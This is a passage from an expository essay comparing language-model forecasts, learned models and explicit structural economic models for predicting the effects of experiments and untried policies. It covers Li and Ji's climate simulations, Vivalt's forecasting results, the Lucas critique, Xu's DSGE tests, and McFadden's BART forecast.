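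The realism of a model's answers was almost useless for judging the accuracy of its effect estimates. Across countries, the rank correlation between errors in the answers and errors in the effects was 0.10. For GPT-4o-mini, only three countries were among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects. Li and Ji also found no consistent relationship in two further climate experiments, one with 5,948 people in 12 countries and the other with 14,837 people in 27.

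Choosing a prompt for the realism of its answers could make predicted treatment effects less accurate. One prompt showed the model the real answers of six similar people from the same country and condition. It produced the most realistic answers from all three models, so a researcher with no experimental results to check against would have chosen it. But it increased the error in treatment effects in 8 of the 9 combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error for the action outcome rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

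Another prompt drew on value-belief-norm theory from environmental psychology, which holds that people's values shape their beliefs about the environment, and that these beliefs create a sense of personal obligation that leads to action. The model had to infer each person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before predicting an answer. The prompt reduced the effect error in 8 of the 9 combinations and lowered the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, more than a third lower than with the basic prompt. It had little consistent influence on realism.

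The theory prompt is a simple hybrid design that counts in favour of explicit structure. Manning and Horton have taken a similar idea further with agents based on social theory. But the reason for the improvement is unclear. If most of the true effects were small, any prompt that led the models to predict smaller effects would have reduced the error, whether or not the theory was correct. The three models were also weak by current standards, and a stronger model might make the same inferences without being told to. Li and Ji leave open whether larger or newer models would behave differently.

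### Predicting actions from attitudes

Actions were much harder to predict than attitudes. The language models' errors for individuals were about 15 to 18 points for belief and policy support, but 40.7 to 43.2 points for action. Errors in treatment effects were also largest for action.

The simulated people's actions matched their beliefs too closely. Belief in climate change correlated with action at only 0.11 among the real participants, but at 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the theory prompt. Adding the theory made the average effects more accurate but the link between belief and action less realistic. Better effect estimates therefore don't prove that a model has the right mechanism, and an auditor who relied on the theory to explain the forecasts would be misled about why people planted trees.

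Li and Ji then edited the interventions to see what the predictions depended on. When they reversed the argument about scientific consensus so that it opposed climate action, GPT-4o-mini's overestimate of the effect on belief shrank by about 4.5 points, which is a change in the sensible direction. Its predictions for action did not follow this pattern. Removing the persuasive content changed them more than reversing it did, and in the opposite direction. Telling the model to treat attitudes and behaviour as separate increased the error for action in all three interventions they tested.

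These results suggest that the model extrapolates actions from attitudes and lacks knowledge of how a particular intervention changes behaviour. Text may be a poor source of this knowledge. The model's estimates were better for interventions based on social norms, which people often write about, than for those that asked participants to imagine a situation, such as their own future. This explanation is a more specific form of Sutton's objection that language models learn what people would say. A simulated bank run could portray depositors' anxiety realistically but be wrong about how many move their money.

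### What a change to the prompt implies

In a real experiment, random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike on average in everything except the treatment. George Gui and Olivier Toubia pointed out that editing a prompt in a simulated experiment doesn't ensure this, because changing one stated fact can also change how a language model fills in the unstated ones.

The withdrawal limit shows how this can go wrong. Let r(t, u) be the share of depositors who withdraw, where t is 1 if the regulator announces a limit and 0 if not, and u stands for circumstances that the prompt leaves out, such as whether a run has already begun. The effect that the regulator wants compares the two announcements under the same circumstances:

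$$\text{true effect}=\sum_u P(u)\,[\,r(1,u)-r(0,u)\,]$$

A model that fills in the circumstances from the prompt computes something else:

$$\text{simulated effect}=\sum_u P(u\mid t=1)\,r(1,u)-\sum_u P(u\mid t=0)\,r(0,u)$$

Suppose that 10 percent of depositors withdraw in calm conditions and 60 percent during a run, and that a withdrawal limit adds 5 points in either case. A model that has learned from text that limits accompany runs might treat a run as 80 percent likely when the prompt mentions a limit and 20 percent likely when it doesn't. It would then predict withdrawals of 55 percent with the limit and 20 percent without it. The simulated effect is 35 points instead of the true 5, and the extra 30 come from the change in the assumed likelihood of a run. The analyst wanted to delete the arrow from the run to the limit in the causal graph, but editing the prompt left it in place.

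The prompt could state whether a run has begun, but there may be many such facts, and mentioning one can give it more weight in the simulated decision than it would have in a real one. Gui and Toubia recommend describing the experimental design in the prompt, to indicate that the intervention is unrelated to everything else. This departs from normal practice with human participants, who usually don't know what the other groups received.

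Some of the model's inference may even be correct, because the alarm that a limit causes is part of its effect. It is hard to let the simulated depositors take the limit as a bad sign while keeping the bank's actual condition the same.

### Results from the newest models

A researcher can also ask a model to forecast the effect directly, without simulating participants. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, did this with six models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6 Astra. She gave each model the studies' registered plans, which describe the experimental design, and asked for the expected effect and a range of likely results. The models had no internet access. She used only papers that first reported their results after the model's knowledge cutoff, and excluded those whose findings had leaked earlier.

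The main sample has 1,459 forecasting questions from 36 papers. Almost all the studies were randomised trials, but the 39 papers from which Vivalt drew the sample also included evaluations of school phone bans and of restrictions on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. Astra, which has the latest cutoff, was tested on 862 questions from 21 papers.

Effects on wages, test scores and purchases have different units, so Vivalt expressed them in standard deviations of the outcome. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations and its average error was 0.098. For a yes-or-no outcome such as withdrawing, those errors equal about 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points if 12 percent of people would withdraw without the intervention.

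The table below gives each model's mean squared error, which penalises large misses heavily, on the papers released since May 2026. The last column subtracts the part due to sampling error in the experiments, and covers the 538 questions for which Vivalt could calculate that part.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | After removing sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | 0.0383 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 0.0323 |
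| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 0.0245 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 0.0149 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 0.0162 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 0.0148 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 0.0160 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 0.0145 |

Every model beat both simple benchmarks. The square root of the corrected error is about 0.20 standard deviations for a forecast of zero and 0.12 for Astra. This is a substantial improvement, but Astra's typical error is still more than half the size of a typical effect.

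Vivalt also compared the forecasts with a harder benchmark, earlier trials of the same intervention. Across 635 older evaluations of development programmes, predicting each result from the average of the other studies of the same intervention gave a median error of 0.093 standard deviations. Astra's error is much lower, but the two sets of studies differ, so part of the gap may be because its questions were easier. The results show that language models forecast better than simple averages. Vivalt didn't test a structural economic model or an agent-based simulation, so it's still unknown how language models would compare with a good explicit model of the same intervention.

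The newer models showed much less of the exaggeration found with GPT-4. A line fitted to predict results from forecasts had a slope of 0.86 for Astra and Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Fable 5. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a uniform twofold exaggeration would give about 0.5. The newer models may be better at estimating the size of effects, but the change of method could account for some of the improvement. They received full research plans and forecast the effects directly, whereas GPT-4 played the part of survey participants.

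The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. The ranges from five of the models contained it between 74.7 and 82.9 percent of the time, but those from GPT-5.1 did so only 65.3 percent of the time. Wider ranges generally accompanied larger errors. By contrast, Chen and her co-authors found that repeated answers didn't indicate which conclusions the model had wrong, although their test didn't ask for a range.

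Selection probably makes the models look more accurate than they are. The registered plans yielded 14,103 questions, but only about a tenth were kept, because a paper had to report a closely matching result in usable units. The plans were unusually detailed, and the models tended to do better with longer ones. A few papers account for much of the total error, so the average is a poor guide to how badly a forecast can fail. Leaked results are a smaller concern, because the models still beat the average-effect benchmark after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those that each model had forecast best.

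### Does accuracy rise with scale?

The clearest gains in predictive accuracy came early. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Forecast and measured effects correlated at 0.07 for GPT-3.5 and 0.89 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts. This was only one study, but few comparisons between successive models show so large a difference.

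Accuracy has risen more steadily on field experiments. With a plain prompt, it went from 61 percent for GPT-3.5 to 66 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and 75 percent for GPT-4o. When the prompt asked the model to name the decisive factors before choosing, accuracy was 68, 76 and 78 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that progress is slowing, but the gains shrank only with the second prompt. The reasoning step added 10 points for GPT-4 Turbo and only 3 for GPT-4o, so the better model depended less on instructions about how to reason.

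Among the models of 2025 and 2026, the evidence for continued improvement is weaker. Astra's mean squared error is 29 percent lower than GPT-5.1's, but only 6 percent lower than Opus 4.6's. Fable 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 on the same questions. Differences this small are hard to interpret, because when Vivalt ran identical requests through Fable 5 twice, on a larger set of papers, its error changed by 8 percent. Using more computation when forecasting also had mixed results. Reducing the reasoning effort and the output limit raised Opus 4.8's error by 9 percent on the most recent papers but slightly lowered Opus 4.6's.

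Vivalt finds that models with higher scores on a general capability index tend to forecast better, though the models are few and the differences aren't always statistically significant. The index doesn't measure scale alone, because successive models differ in training data and methods as well as computation, and none of these studies varied only computation. These results fit Sutton's expectation that forecasts improve without anyone adding a theory of behaviour, but 21 papers are too few to show whether the improvement has continued since Opus 4.6.

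## Can a model trained on the past predict responses to a policy never tried?

A randomised trial usually adds one intervention to a society whose other rules stay the same. A new law or central bank policy can also change what people expect for years ahead, and people act on those expectations. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that past behaviour can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour under a new policy. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, is the main theoretical objection to relying on learned models alone.

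### The rebate example

Suppose households plan ten years ahead and each year spend 0.9 of their average yearly income over that period. The government sends each household a one-off rebate of 1,000. This raises the household's average yearly income by 100, so it spends 90 more each year. An analyst with data on several past rebates regresses spending on the rebate received that year and finds that each unit of rebate raises that year's spending by 0.09.

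The government then promises a rebate of 1,000 every year. The analyst multiplies 1,000 by 0.09 and forecasts 90 of extra spending a year. But the promise raises average yearly income by the full 1,000, so households spend 900 more a year, ten times the forecast.

The regression described the past correctly, but its forecast would fail even if the government had assigned the old rebates at random, so that 0.09 was the true causal effect of a one-off rebate. This error is therefore different from treating whatever accompanies a withdrawal limit as an effect of the limit. Data on more one-off rebates would only make the estimate of 0.09 more precise.

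If a rebate of 1,000 a year lasts for n of the ten years, yearly spending rises by

$$\Delta C = 0.9\times\frac{1000\,n}{10} = 90\,n$$

The 0.9 and the ten-year horizon are structural parameters because they stay the same however long the rebate lasts. The regression coefficient, 0.09n, changes with the rebate's length, n. Economists call a coefficient like the 0.09 "reduced-form" because it mixes structural parameters with the policy in force at the time.

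A new policy can change a structural parameter that was assumed to stay fixed. If a guaranteed rebate of 1,000 made households feel secure enough to spend 95% of their average income, a household with an income of 40,000 before the rebate would raise its spending from 36,000 to 38,950. The rise of 2,950 is more than three times what the spending rule predicts.

The analyst could improve the regression by including earlier rebates. Since households spread each surprise rebate over ten years, the new regression would forecast 90 of extra spending in the first year of the permanent rebate, 180 in the second and 900 in the tenth. Households would actually spend the extra 900 from the first year, so the forecast would be too low until the tenth. Lucas (1976) found in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that forecast errors shrink in the same way when people receive a constant yearly supplement to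 their income. But if the supplement grows at a steady rate, the forecast can stay too high or too low by a fixed proportion forever.

### The general argument

The best-known case, which Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas recount in *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, concerns inflation and unemployment. Economists saw in historical data that unemployment was low when inflation was high, and policymakers came to believe they could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. Once workers and firms expected the inflation, workers demanded higher wages and firms hired fewer people. In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high.

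Lucas wrote the general problem as an equation for how the economy moves from one period to the next:

$$y_{t+1}=F\big(y_t,\;x_t,\;\theta(\lambda),\;\varepsilon_t\big)$$

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the policy in a given period, such as this year's tax rate, and ε is a random shock. λ is the rule by which the government sets policy, and θ describes how people behave. The forecasting models of the time treated θ as fixed. Lucas argued that it depends on λ, because people choose what is best for them given their expectations, which depend on the rule. In the rebate example, λ is n, the number of years the rebate lasts, and θ is 0.09n.

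The errors can go in either direction. Lucas also considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. If firms expect the credit to disappear, they bring purchases forward, so a temporary credit has a larger effect than a permanent one. He assumed a 14 percent cost of capital, 15 percent depreciation, and a credit that is typically off for five years and then on for one. Switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as an estimate that assumes a permanent credit would predict. For a credit that comes and goes almost every year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas thought the true ratios would be somewhat smaller because firms take time to adjust. The permanent policy has the larger effect in the rebate example but the smaller effect here, so no single correction would fix both forecasts.

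A model can forecast well and still be subject to the Lucas critique. Lucas praised the short-term forecasts of his day, but pointed out that forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating their equations and adjusting them after recent errors. These corrections help a forecaster follow a change in behaviour once it has begun, but not predict how a new rule will change behaviour. A language model that forecasts next month's deposits well could have the same weakness.

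The critique also limits what explicit models can do. Lucas's remedy is to model people's decisions and recompute them under the new rule, which requires knowing what people expect. He thought this was possible for rules that the public understands, but he doubted that any conceivable model could forecast the response to a series of unannounced decisions that follow no pattern. The response to an unprecedented withdrawal limit announced on a Friday night is nearly as hard to forecast, because depositors have no settled view of what the regulator will do next. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence".

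### Rare states and new rules

A model trained on the past can fail when conditions are rare in its data or when a policy rule has never been in force. A one-off rebate of 20,000 is a rare condition if every earlier rebate was about 1,000. If households follow the same spending rule as before, they spend 1,800 more, and the regression predicts this correctly by extending its line. The regression fails if they treat large sums differently, but a few observations of large rebates would reveal the error.

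The permanent rebate is a new rule. In its first year, a household has its usual income and a rebate of 1,000, so the data look the same as after a one-off rebate. Only the household's expectations differ, so more data on one-off rebates, however much we had, would not show how it responds to a permanent one.

Many real changes involve both difficulties. A country that limits withdrawals for the first time usually does so during an unusually severe run.

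### A transformer in a simulated economy

Nobody can rerun history under a different rule, but a researcher can rerun a simulated economy. Gupta and Imas did this, following a suggestion by the economist Pontus Rendahl. They simulated data from a New Keynesian model, a standard structural model of interest rates, inflation and output. A simple version, which McKay and Wolf (2023) use as an illustration in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, has three equations:

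$$y_t = E_t y_{t+1}-\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,(i_t-E_t\pi_{t+1})$$

$$\pi_t=\kappa y_t+\beta E_t\pi_{t+1}+u_t$$

$$i_t=\phi\,\pi_t+\nu_t$$

In these equations, y is output, π is inflation, i is the interest rate, and E denotes what people expect for the next period. In the first equation, households spend less when the interest rate is high relative to expected inflation, and more when they expect output to be high. In the second, firms raise prices when output is high, when they expect inflation, or when a shock u raises their costs. The third is the central bank's rule, and ν is a surprise departure from it. The structural parameters are γ, κ and β, and φ is the policy.

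If a cost shock lasts one period, inflation rises by u/(1 + κφ/γ). When κ and γ are equal, inflation rises by 0.4u if the central bank sets φ = 1.5 and by 0.25u if it sets φ = 3. A regression of inflation on cost shocks under the first rule would give a coefficient of 0.4, which would be too high under the second.

Gupta and Imas trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on data from this kind of economy. They then tested it on parameter settings that were not in the training data. Over 50 simulated periods, its forecasts of output, inflation and the interest rate were close to the true values but slightly underestimated the largest swings.

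They also tested how well the transformer traced the effects of a single shock under the held-out settings, which is closer to what a policymaker needs. It generally got the initial direction right and the long-run size roughly right. In between, its predictions oscillated too much and sometimes changed sign when the true effect didn't. Gupta and Imas concluded that the transformer hadn't fully learned the structure of the economy. A central bank that relied on it might expect a rate rise to raise inflation a year later when it would lower it.

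For comparison, they fitted a linear reduced-form model that predicted each variable from past values. Its mean squared error was about ten times the transformer's, and it greatly overestimated the immediate effects of shocks. In *Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, the blogger kawine took the tenfold difference as another example of the bitter lesson.

Gupta and Imas acknowledged in a later correction that the comparison was less fair than it looked. They had given the transformer the economy's parameters and random shocks, which a real forecaster can't observe, while the linear model had only past outcomes. The transformer still had to learn how parameters and shocks produce outcomes, but it didn't have to infer the rule in force from the outcomes. Gupta and Imas added that a linear model is hard to improve on here because it already fits this kind of economy well.

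In a follow-up, Gupta and Imas trained a transformer on outcomes alone and compared it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data. They report that the transformer's error was much lower. This supports the view that transformers forecast better than the methods of the 1970s, but Lucas argued that forecasting well is not evidence of predicting the effects of policy changes well. Gupta and Imas say their results may not extend to large changes of regime, and they doubt that existing structural models can handle these either. They nevertheless suggest that economists treat structure as "something which can be learned, rather than assumed".

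### Extreme shocks and new rules

Wenli Xu ran a larger set of tests in *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026). A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model is a structural model of a whole economy in which households and firms plan ahead under uncertainty. The New Keynesian model is one kind. Xu used eight DSGE models as simulated economies, from one with 11 variables to the European Central Bank's New Area-Wide Model, which has 230.

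In each economy, Xu trained five models to predict the next period's variables from the current variables and the coming shocks. They ranged from a linear regression to transformers. The training data covered 5,000 periods with one policy rule and shocks of ordinary size. The tests covered ordinary periods, periods with shocks five times as large, and periods under a different rule.

In ordinary periods, the errors were about 0.004 to 0.08 of a variable's usual standard deviation. The table below gives the transformer's errors on the two harder tests. "Wide" training uses the same number of periods, but the structural model generates them under a range of shock sizes and four alternative rules.

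| Economy and its new rule | Large shocks, ordinary training | Large shocks, wide training | New rule, ordinary training | New rule, wide training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, more persistent government spending | 3.82 | 1.50 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Stronger central bank response to inflation | 4.33 | 2.01 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| More generous unemployment benefit | 3.68 | 2.88 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Higher carbon tax | 4.40 | 6.52 | 6.91 | 0.31 |
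| Lower cost of starting a firm | 3.93 | 5.21 | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| European Central Bank model, stronger response to inflation | 3.53 | 1.86 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Xu reports that wide training roughly halves the error of the more flexible models under large shocks, and reduces the error under some new rules by a factor of 10 to 280. The factor is about 670 for the linear regression in the firm-entry economy. But wide training made the transformer less accurate under large shocks in the carbon and firm-entry economies. Xu attributes this to the slow pace at which the carbon stock and the number of firms change, which left much of the wide training data far from ordinary conditions.

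Flexible networks fail under large shocks mainly because they don't extrapolate well. In this test, the linear regression had a smaller error than the transformer in every economy, including an error of 0.25 in the government spending economy. Even in the European Central Bank model, which Xu solved in a linear form, the transformer's error was 3.53, compared with 0.33 for the regression. The networks were small and only modestly tuned, and Xu says their results don't prove a limit on what learned models can do.

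Under new rules, however, linear regression did worse than the transformer, with errors of 5.68 for the unemployment benefit and 18.88 for the cost of starting a firm. Extending a fitted line can work when conditions are extreme, but not when new rules change the relationship the line describes.

The errors under new rules were large only where the rule moved the economy into unfamiliar conditions. A more generous benefit raises the usual level of unemployment, and cheaper entry raises the number of firms by more than 40 percent. A stronger response to inflation mostly makes fluctuations smaller, so the economy stays within the range covered in training. In that case, the transformer's error was only 0.16 to 0.19, and wide training helped little or did harm. Xu's largest errors therefore seem to come from the new rule and the unfamiliar conditions together. Changing the rule alone caused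 a much smaller error in these economies, though the rebate example shows that it can be large in principle.

The networks also didn't have to handle an unseen rule, because one of the four alternative rules in the wide training data was the one used in the test, as Xu acknowledges. The result shows that it is useful to have data on a rule before anyone has tried it, and that a structural model can supply such data. Xu has released a stricter test that withholds the tested rule, but has not yet reported its results. Xu also didn't compare the wide data with equally varied data from a source that contains no economic theory, so the benefit may come from variety alone. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) applies a related idea to forecasting, with a transformer trained on both simulated and real data.

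Another of Xu's results counts against explicit models. Under large shocks, a linear approximation of the government spending economy, derived from the true equations, had an error of about 0.80, while a simple neural network trained only on ordinary data had an error of about 0.37. The approximation is good near the economy's usual state, but far from that state even a model derived from the correct theory can be worse than one that includes no theory.

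### When a learned model could adapt to a new rule

Xu offers a proposition about when knowledge learned under one rule carries over to another. It separates how the economy works from how the government acts:

$$x_{t+1}=G(x_t,\,a_t,\,\varepsilon_{t+1};\,\theta),\qquad a_t=r_\psi(x_t)$$

The state x and the government's action a determine the next state through G, which contains the structural parameters θ. The rule r, described by ψ, determines the action. A model can predict the effects of a new rule by replacing r if it has learned G separately from r, but not if it has learned only their combined effect.

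Public debt is a simple example. Ignoring interest, next year's debt is this year's debt plus spending minus taxes. Suppose the government's rule is to collect taxes equal to a tenth of the debt. With a debt of 100 and spending of 8, next year's debt is 98. A model trained on the past may learn only that next year's debt is 0.9 times this year's debt, plus spending. If the government raises the share to a fifth, that model still predicts 98, but the debt will be 88. A model that has learned the relation between debt, spending and taxes gets 88 by substituting the new rule.

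The separation is exact only for quantities that past decisions have already settled, such as debt or the stock of machines. Household spending depends on expected future taxes, so a new tax rule changes how people spend before it changes the taxes they pay. For such forward-looking behaviour, G itself changes with the rule. Xu concludes that "re-solving structure—not more data" is the only way to find the response to a new rule. Bank withdrawals are also forward-looking, because they depend on what depositors expect to happen.

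### Using past surprises instead of a full model

McKay and Wolf show that the right data can sometimes replace a full structural model. They use policy shocks, which are departures from the usual rule. A shock can take effect at once or be announced for a later period.

In the rebate example, suppose a government has never paid a permanent rebate but has occasionally promised a single rebate for this year, next year or some later year. If researchers measure the effect of each kind of promise, they will find that spending rises by 90 a year from the day of the promise, whichever of the next ten years the money is due. A permanent rebate is equivalent to making all ten promises at once. By adding the ten effects, the researchers can correctly predict that spending will rise by 900 a year from the first year, without knowing that households spend 0.9 of their income or plan ten years ahead.

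An older method, by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, would represent the permanent rebate as a new surprise every year, so households would receive the same payments but not expect them. It would forecast 90 in the first year and 180 in the second, like the regression that includes earlier rebates.

For a rule that responds to the economy, the researcher has to choose the mix of shocks. Take an oil price rise that pushes up inflation, and a new rule under which the interest rate equals φ̃ times inflation. The researcher finds the list of shocks ν, all announced at the start, that solves

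$$i+\Theta_i\,\nu=\tilde\phi\,\big(\pi+\Theta_\pi\,\nu\big)$$

Here i and π are the paths of the interest rate and inflation after the oil price rise under the old rule, and each Θ contains the measured effects of the shocks on one of them. The solution makes the new rule hold in every period and makes people expect it to. Adding the effects of the same shocks on output gives the response of output under the new rule, without using the structural parameters γ, κ and β.

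The proof requires a policy's effects to be proportional to its size and the same in all circumstances. It also requires people to care only about the expected path of the policy, not the reason for it. McKay and Wolf show that many business-cycle models meet this last requirement. They warn that their method is poorly suited to policies that permanently shift the economy, such as a new inflation target. The requirement also fails if the policymaker knows something the public doesn't, because people then learn from the policy itself.

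The withdrawal limit violates both conditions, since it may signal bad news and a small change in fear can turn a modest outflow into a run. The method also needs T distinct kinds of shock to reproduce any possible path over T periods, and history seldom provides more than a few. McKay and Wolf used two well-studied kinds of monetary shock and chose the mix that came closest to each new rule. For the economy's response to one kind of investment shock, these mixes approximated several rules well, but not a fixed interest rate.

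Their result shows that Xu's conclusion is too strong as a general claim. More data can reveal the response to an untried rule, if the data include the right announcements and the two conditions hold. But someone still has to assume those conditions, which are a kind of explicit structure, though much less than a full model of the economy.

### Do the results carry over to language models?

Neither study in simulated economies tested a pretrained language model. Both trained their networks from scratch on numbers alone, and Xu's ordinary training used data from only one policy rule. A language model's training text covers hundreds of tax systems and monetary policies, including temporary and permanent versions of similar measures. It also includes accounts of the withdrawal limits in Argentina in 2001, Cyprus in 2013 and Greece in 2015. In this respect, a language model's training is closer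 to Xu's wide training than to Xu's ordinary training.

A language model can also take account of what people expect. In the regression, a permanent rebate looks the same in its first year as a one-off rebate, because the data contain only the amount, but a prompt can state that the rebate is permanent. Gupta and Imas gave their first transformer a similar advantage by supplying the economy's structural parameters, though a user can state how long a policy will last without knowing such parameters.

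The model's training data probably also includes the Lucas critique and many explanations of why people save temporary income, but the model may not use this knowledge when it makes a forecast. In Li and Ji's climate experiments, language models estimated treatment effects more accurately when the prompt set out a published theory of environmental behaviour. If their training data already covered the theory, that alone was not enough for them to apply it.

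Reading about many rules is also weaker training than Xu's. Xu's simulated data contained 500 periods under each of four alternative rules, with everything else about the economy held fixed. Argentina, Cyprus and Greece each limited withdrawals in a different crisis, with different banks and levels of trust in the government. A language model has to infer from such cases how much of the outflow was due to the limit. If the proposed rule has no close precedent, the model has no accounts of the outcome to learn from.

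Language models may have an advantage when people don't understand a new policy, which is where Lucas saw least hope for any model. His approach assumes that people do understand it. If they don't, the forecast depends on how they interpret the announcement, and a model trained on what people have written about past announcements may help predict that. The simulated economies provide no evidence on this, because the people in them always understand the rules.

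The simulations also favour explicit models because the true economy in both studies is the structural model itself. The data it generates about a new rule are therefore correct by construction. In a real economy the structural model may be wrong, and Xu warns that its synthetic data could then be "confidently wrong" in exactly the conditions where no real data can correct them. For example, a network trained on Rajan and Ruaño's bank simulation would learn that withdrawal limits never frighten depositors, because the simulated depositors apparently don't know about the limit.

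## How have explicit models done when tested against real changes?

A harder test than a simulated economy is to compare an explicit model's forecast with what happened after a real change.

### Forecasts of options that people had never had

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues forecast what share of commuting trips in the San Francisco Bay Area would be on BART, a new rail system. The official forecast was 15 percent. McFadden's team forecast 6.3 percent, and the actual share was 6.2 percent.

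The team surveyed commuters before BART was available to them, so it had no data on rail passengers. It estimated instead how commuters traded time against money when they chose between cars and buses. In this type of model, known as a logit model, each way of travelling has a value V, which falls as its cost and travel time rise. The share of people who choose option j is

$$P_j=\frac{e^{V_j}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}},\qquad V_j=-a\cdot\text{cost}_j-b\cdot\text{time}_j$$

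Once the modeller has estimated a and b, adding a train requires only its fare and journey time. In an invented example, the car has a value of −1 and the bus −2, so 73 percent of commuters drive. A train with a value of −3 attracts 9 percent of commuters. Most of them are former drivers, because the formula rests on the strong assumption that a new option takes passengers from the existing ones in proportion to their shares. If the train is much like the bus, it will take more bus passengers and fewer drivers than the formula predicts.

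McFadden later wrote that his team had been lucky to come so close, given the uncertainty of its forecast. The actual share came from a survey in which 39 of 631 commuters used BART, so sampling error alone would typically shift it by about one percentage point. The team's forecast for people driving alone was less accurate, at 55.8 percent against 59.9 percent in the survey. The official forecast also came from an explicit model, a cruder one that represented flows of trips between districts rather than individual choices. The episode is therefore good evidence for modelling individual choice, but it doesn't compare explicit models with learned ones.

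Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin (2006) ran a similar test using PROGRESA, a Mexican school subsidy. It paid poor rural families whose children attended school, and it started in randomly chosen villages, so researchers could measure its effect. Todd and Wolpin estimated a model of parents' decisions about schooling and having children, using only data from families not receiving the subsidy. They reported that the model's predictions tracked the measured effects.

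Such a prediction is possible because families without a subsidy already face different costs of schooling. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, and wages vary. Gechter, Samii and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference*, set out a simple version of Todd and Wolpin's reasoning. Let n be the family's other income, e the child's wage and g the grant, and let y be 1 if the child attends school and 0 if the child works. The family can then spend

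$$c=n+e(1-y)+g\,y=(n+g)+(e-g)(1-y)$$

The right-hand side describes a family with no grant, an income of n + g and a child's wage of e − g. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000, the child could earn 300, and the grant for attending school is 100. The family has 1,100 if the child attends school and 1,300 if the child works. An unsubsidised family with an income of 1,100 and a child's wage of 200 has the same two options, and the modeller can look up what such families do. This works only if families with different child wages value schooling similarly in other respects, and if the grant matters to parents only as money.

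When Boston was about to change which schools each family could apply to, Parag Pathak and Peng Shi forecast the results from how families had ranked schools in the past. They published their forecasts in *Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals* before families had submitted any choices under the new plan, so they could not adjust the models to fit the outcome.

The results were mixed. In one of the two school grades that Pathak and Shi examined in *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, a simple ad hoc model did as well as their structural models. Much of the structural models' error came from one of their inputs, a separate forecast of who would apply. When Pathak and Shi replaced this forecast with the characteristics of the actual applicants, the structural models beat the ad hoc one. Re-estimating the models on the choices families made after the policy change did little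 to improve their accuracy. This suggests that families' tastes stayed the same when the policy changed, and so met the Lucas critique's standard for a structural parameter.

Nobody could have known in advance who would actually apply, so the corrected result overstates how well the city could have forecast. But the correction shows a practical advantage of explicit models, since Pathak and Shi could replace one faulty part and see how much of the error disappeared.

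All three changes involved things that people already weighed against each other, such as minutes, money and distance. A withdrawal limit only partly involves such trade-offs. Some savers already accept less access to their money in return for more interest, so a modeller could estimate how much they dislike waiting for cash. But the modeller would have no similar everyday choices from which to estimate the fear that the announcement might cause.

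### Moving a model from one group of people to another

In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) tested more systematically whether structure helps with unfamiliar cases. They used data from 44 groups of participants in economics experiments. The participants had considered lotteries with two possible prizes and stated the sure payment they would value as much as each one (its certainty equivalent).

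The researchers compared two economic models with two flexible algorithms. In expected utility theory, a person weights the utility of each prize by its probability, and one parameter measures aversion to risk. Cumulative prospect theory, which has four parameters, also lets people distort probabilities and treat losses differently from gains. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries into groups and predicts one value per group. Kernel regression bases each prediction on the answers to similar lotteries.

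When the researchers estimated and tested the methods on separate observations from the same group, both flexible algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but the margin was small. Prospect theory's error was on average 6% higher than the random forest's.

They then estimated each method on one group and tested it on another. Transfer error is the error that a method makes on the second group. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so the researchers also divided this error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the second group:

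$$\text{normalised transfer error}=\frac{e(\sigma_A,B)}{\min_m e(\sigma^m_B,B)}$$

Here σ_A is the prediction rule estimated on group A, e(σ_A, B) is its error on group B, and σ^m_B is the rule that method m produces when fitted to B itself. A value of 1 means using data from another group did not increase the error. The table gives the range from the 5th to 95th percentile over all pairs of groups.

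| Method | Transfer error in dollars | Normalised transfer error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

The lower ends are nearly the same, but the upper ends are far apart. The random forest had a smaller error than prospect theory in about 35 percent of the pairs, but it was seldom much better, and in the most extreme pair its error was almost 33 times as large. In this test, structure helped mainly by protecting against very large errors.

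The gap almost vanished when the lotteries stayed the same. Thirty of the groups came from a single study in 30 countries, and 29 of them had valued the same 27 lotteries. Among these 30 groups, the ranges of transfer error were indistinguishable across the methods. The flexible algorithms therefore handled a change of people as well as the economic models did, but had trouble when the lotteries changed.

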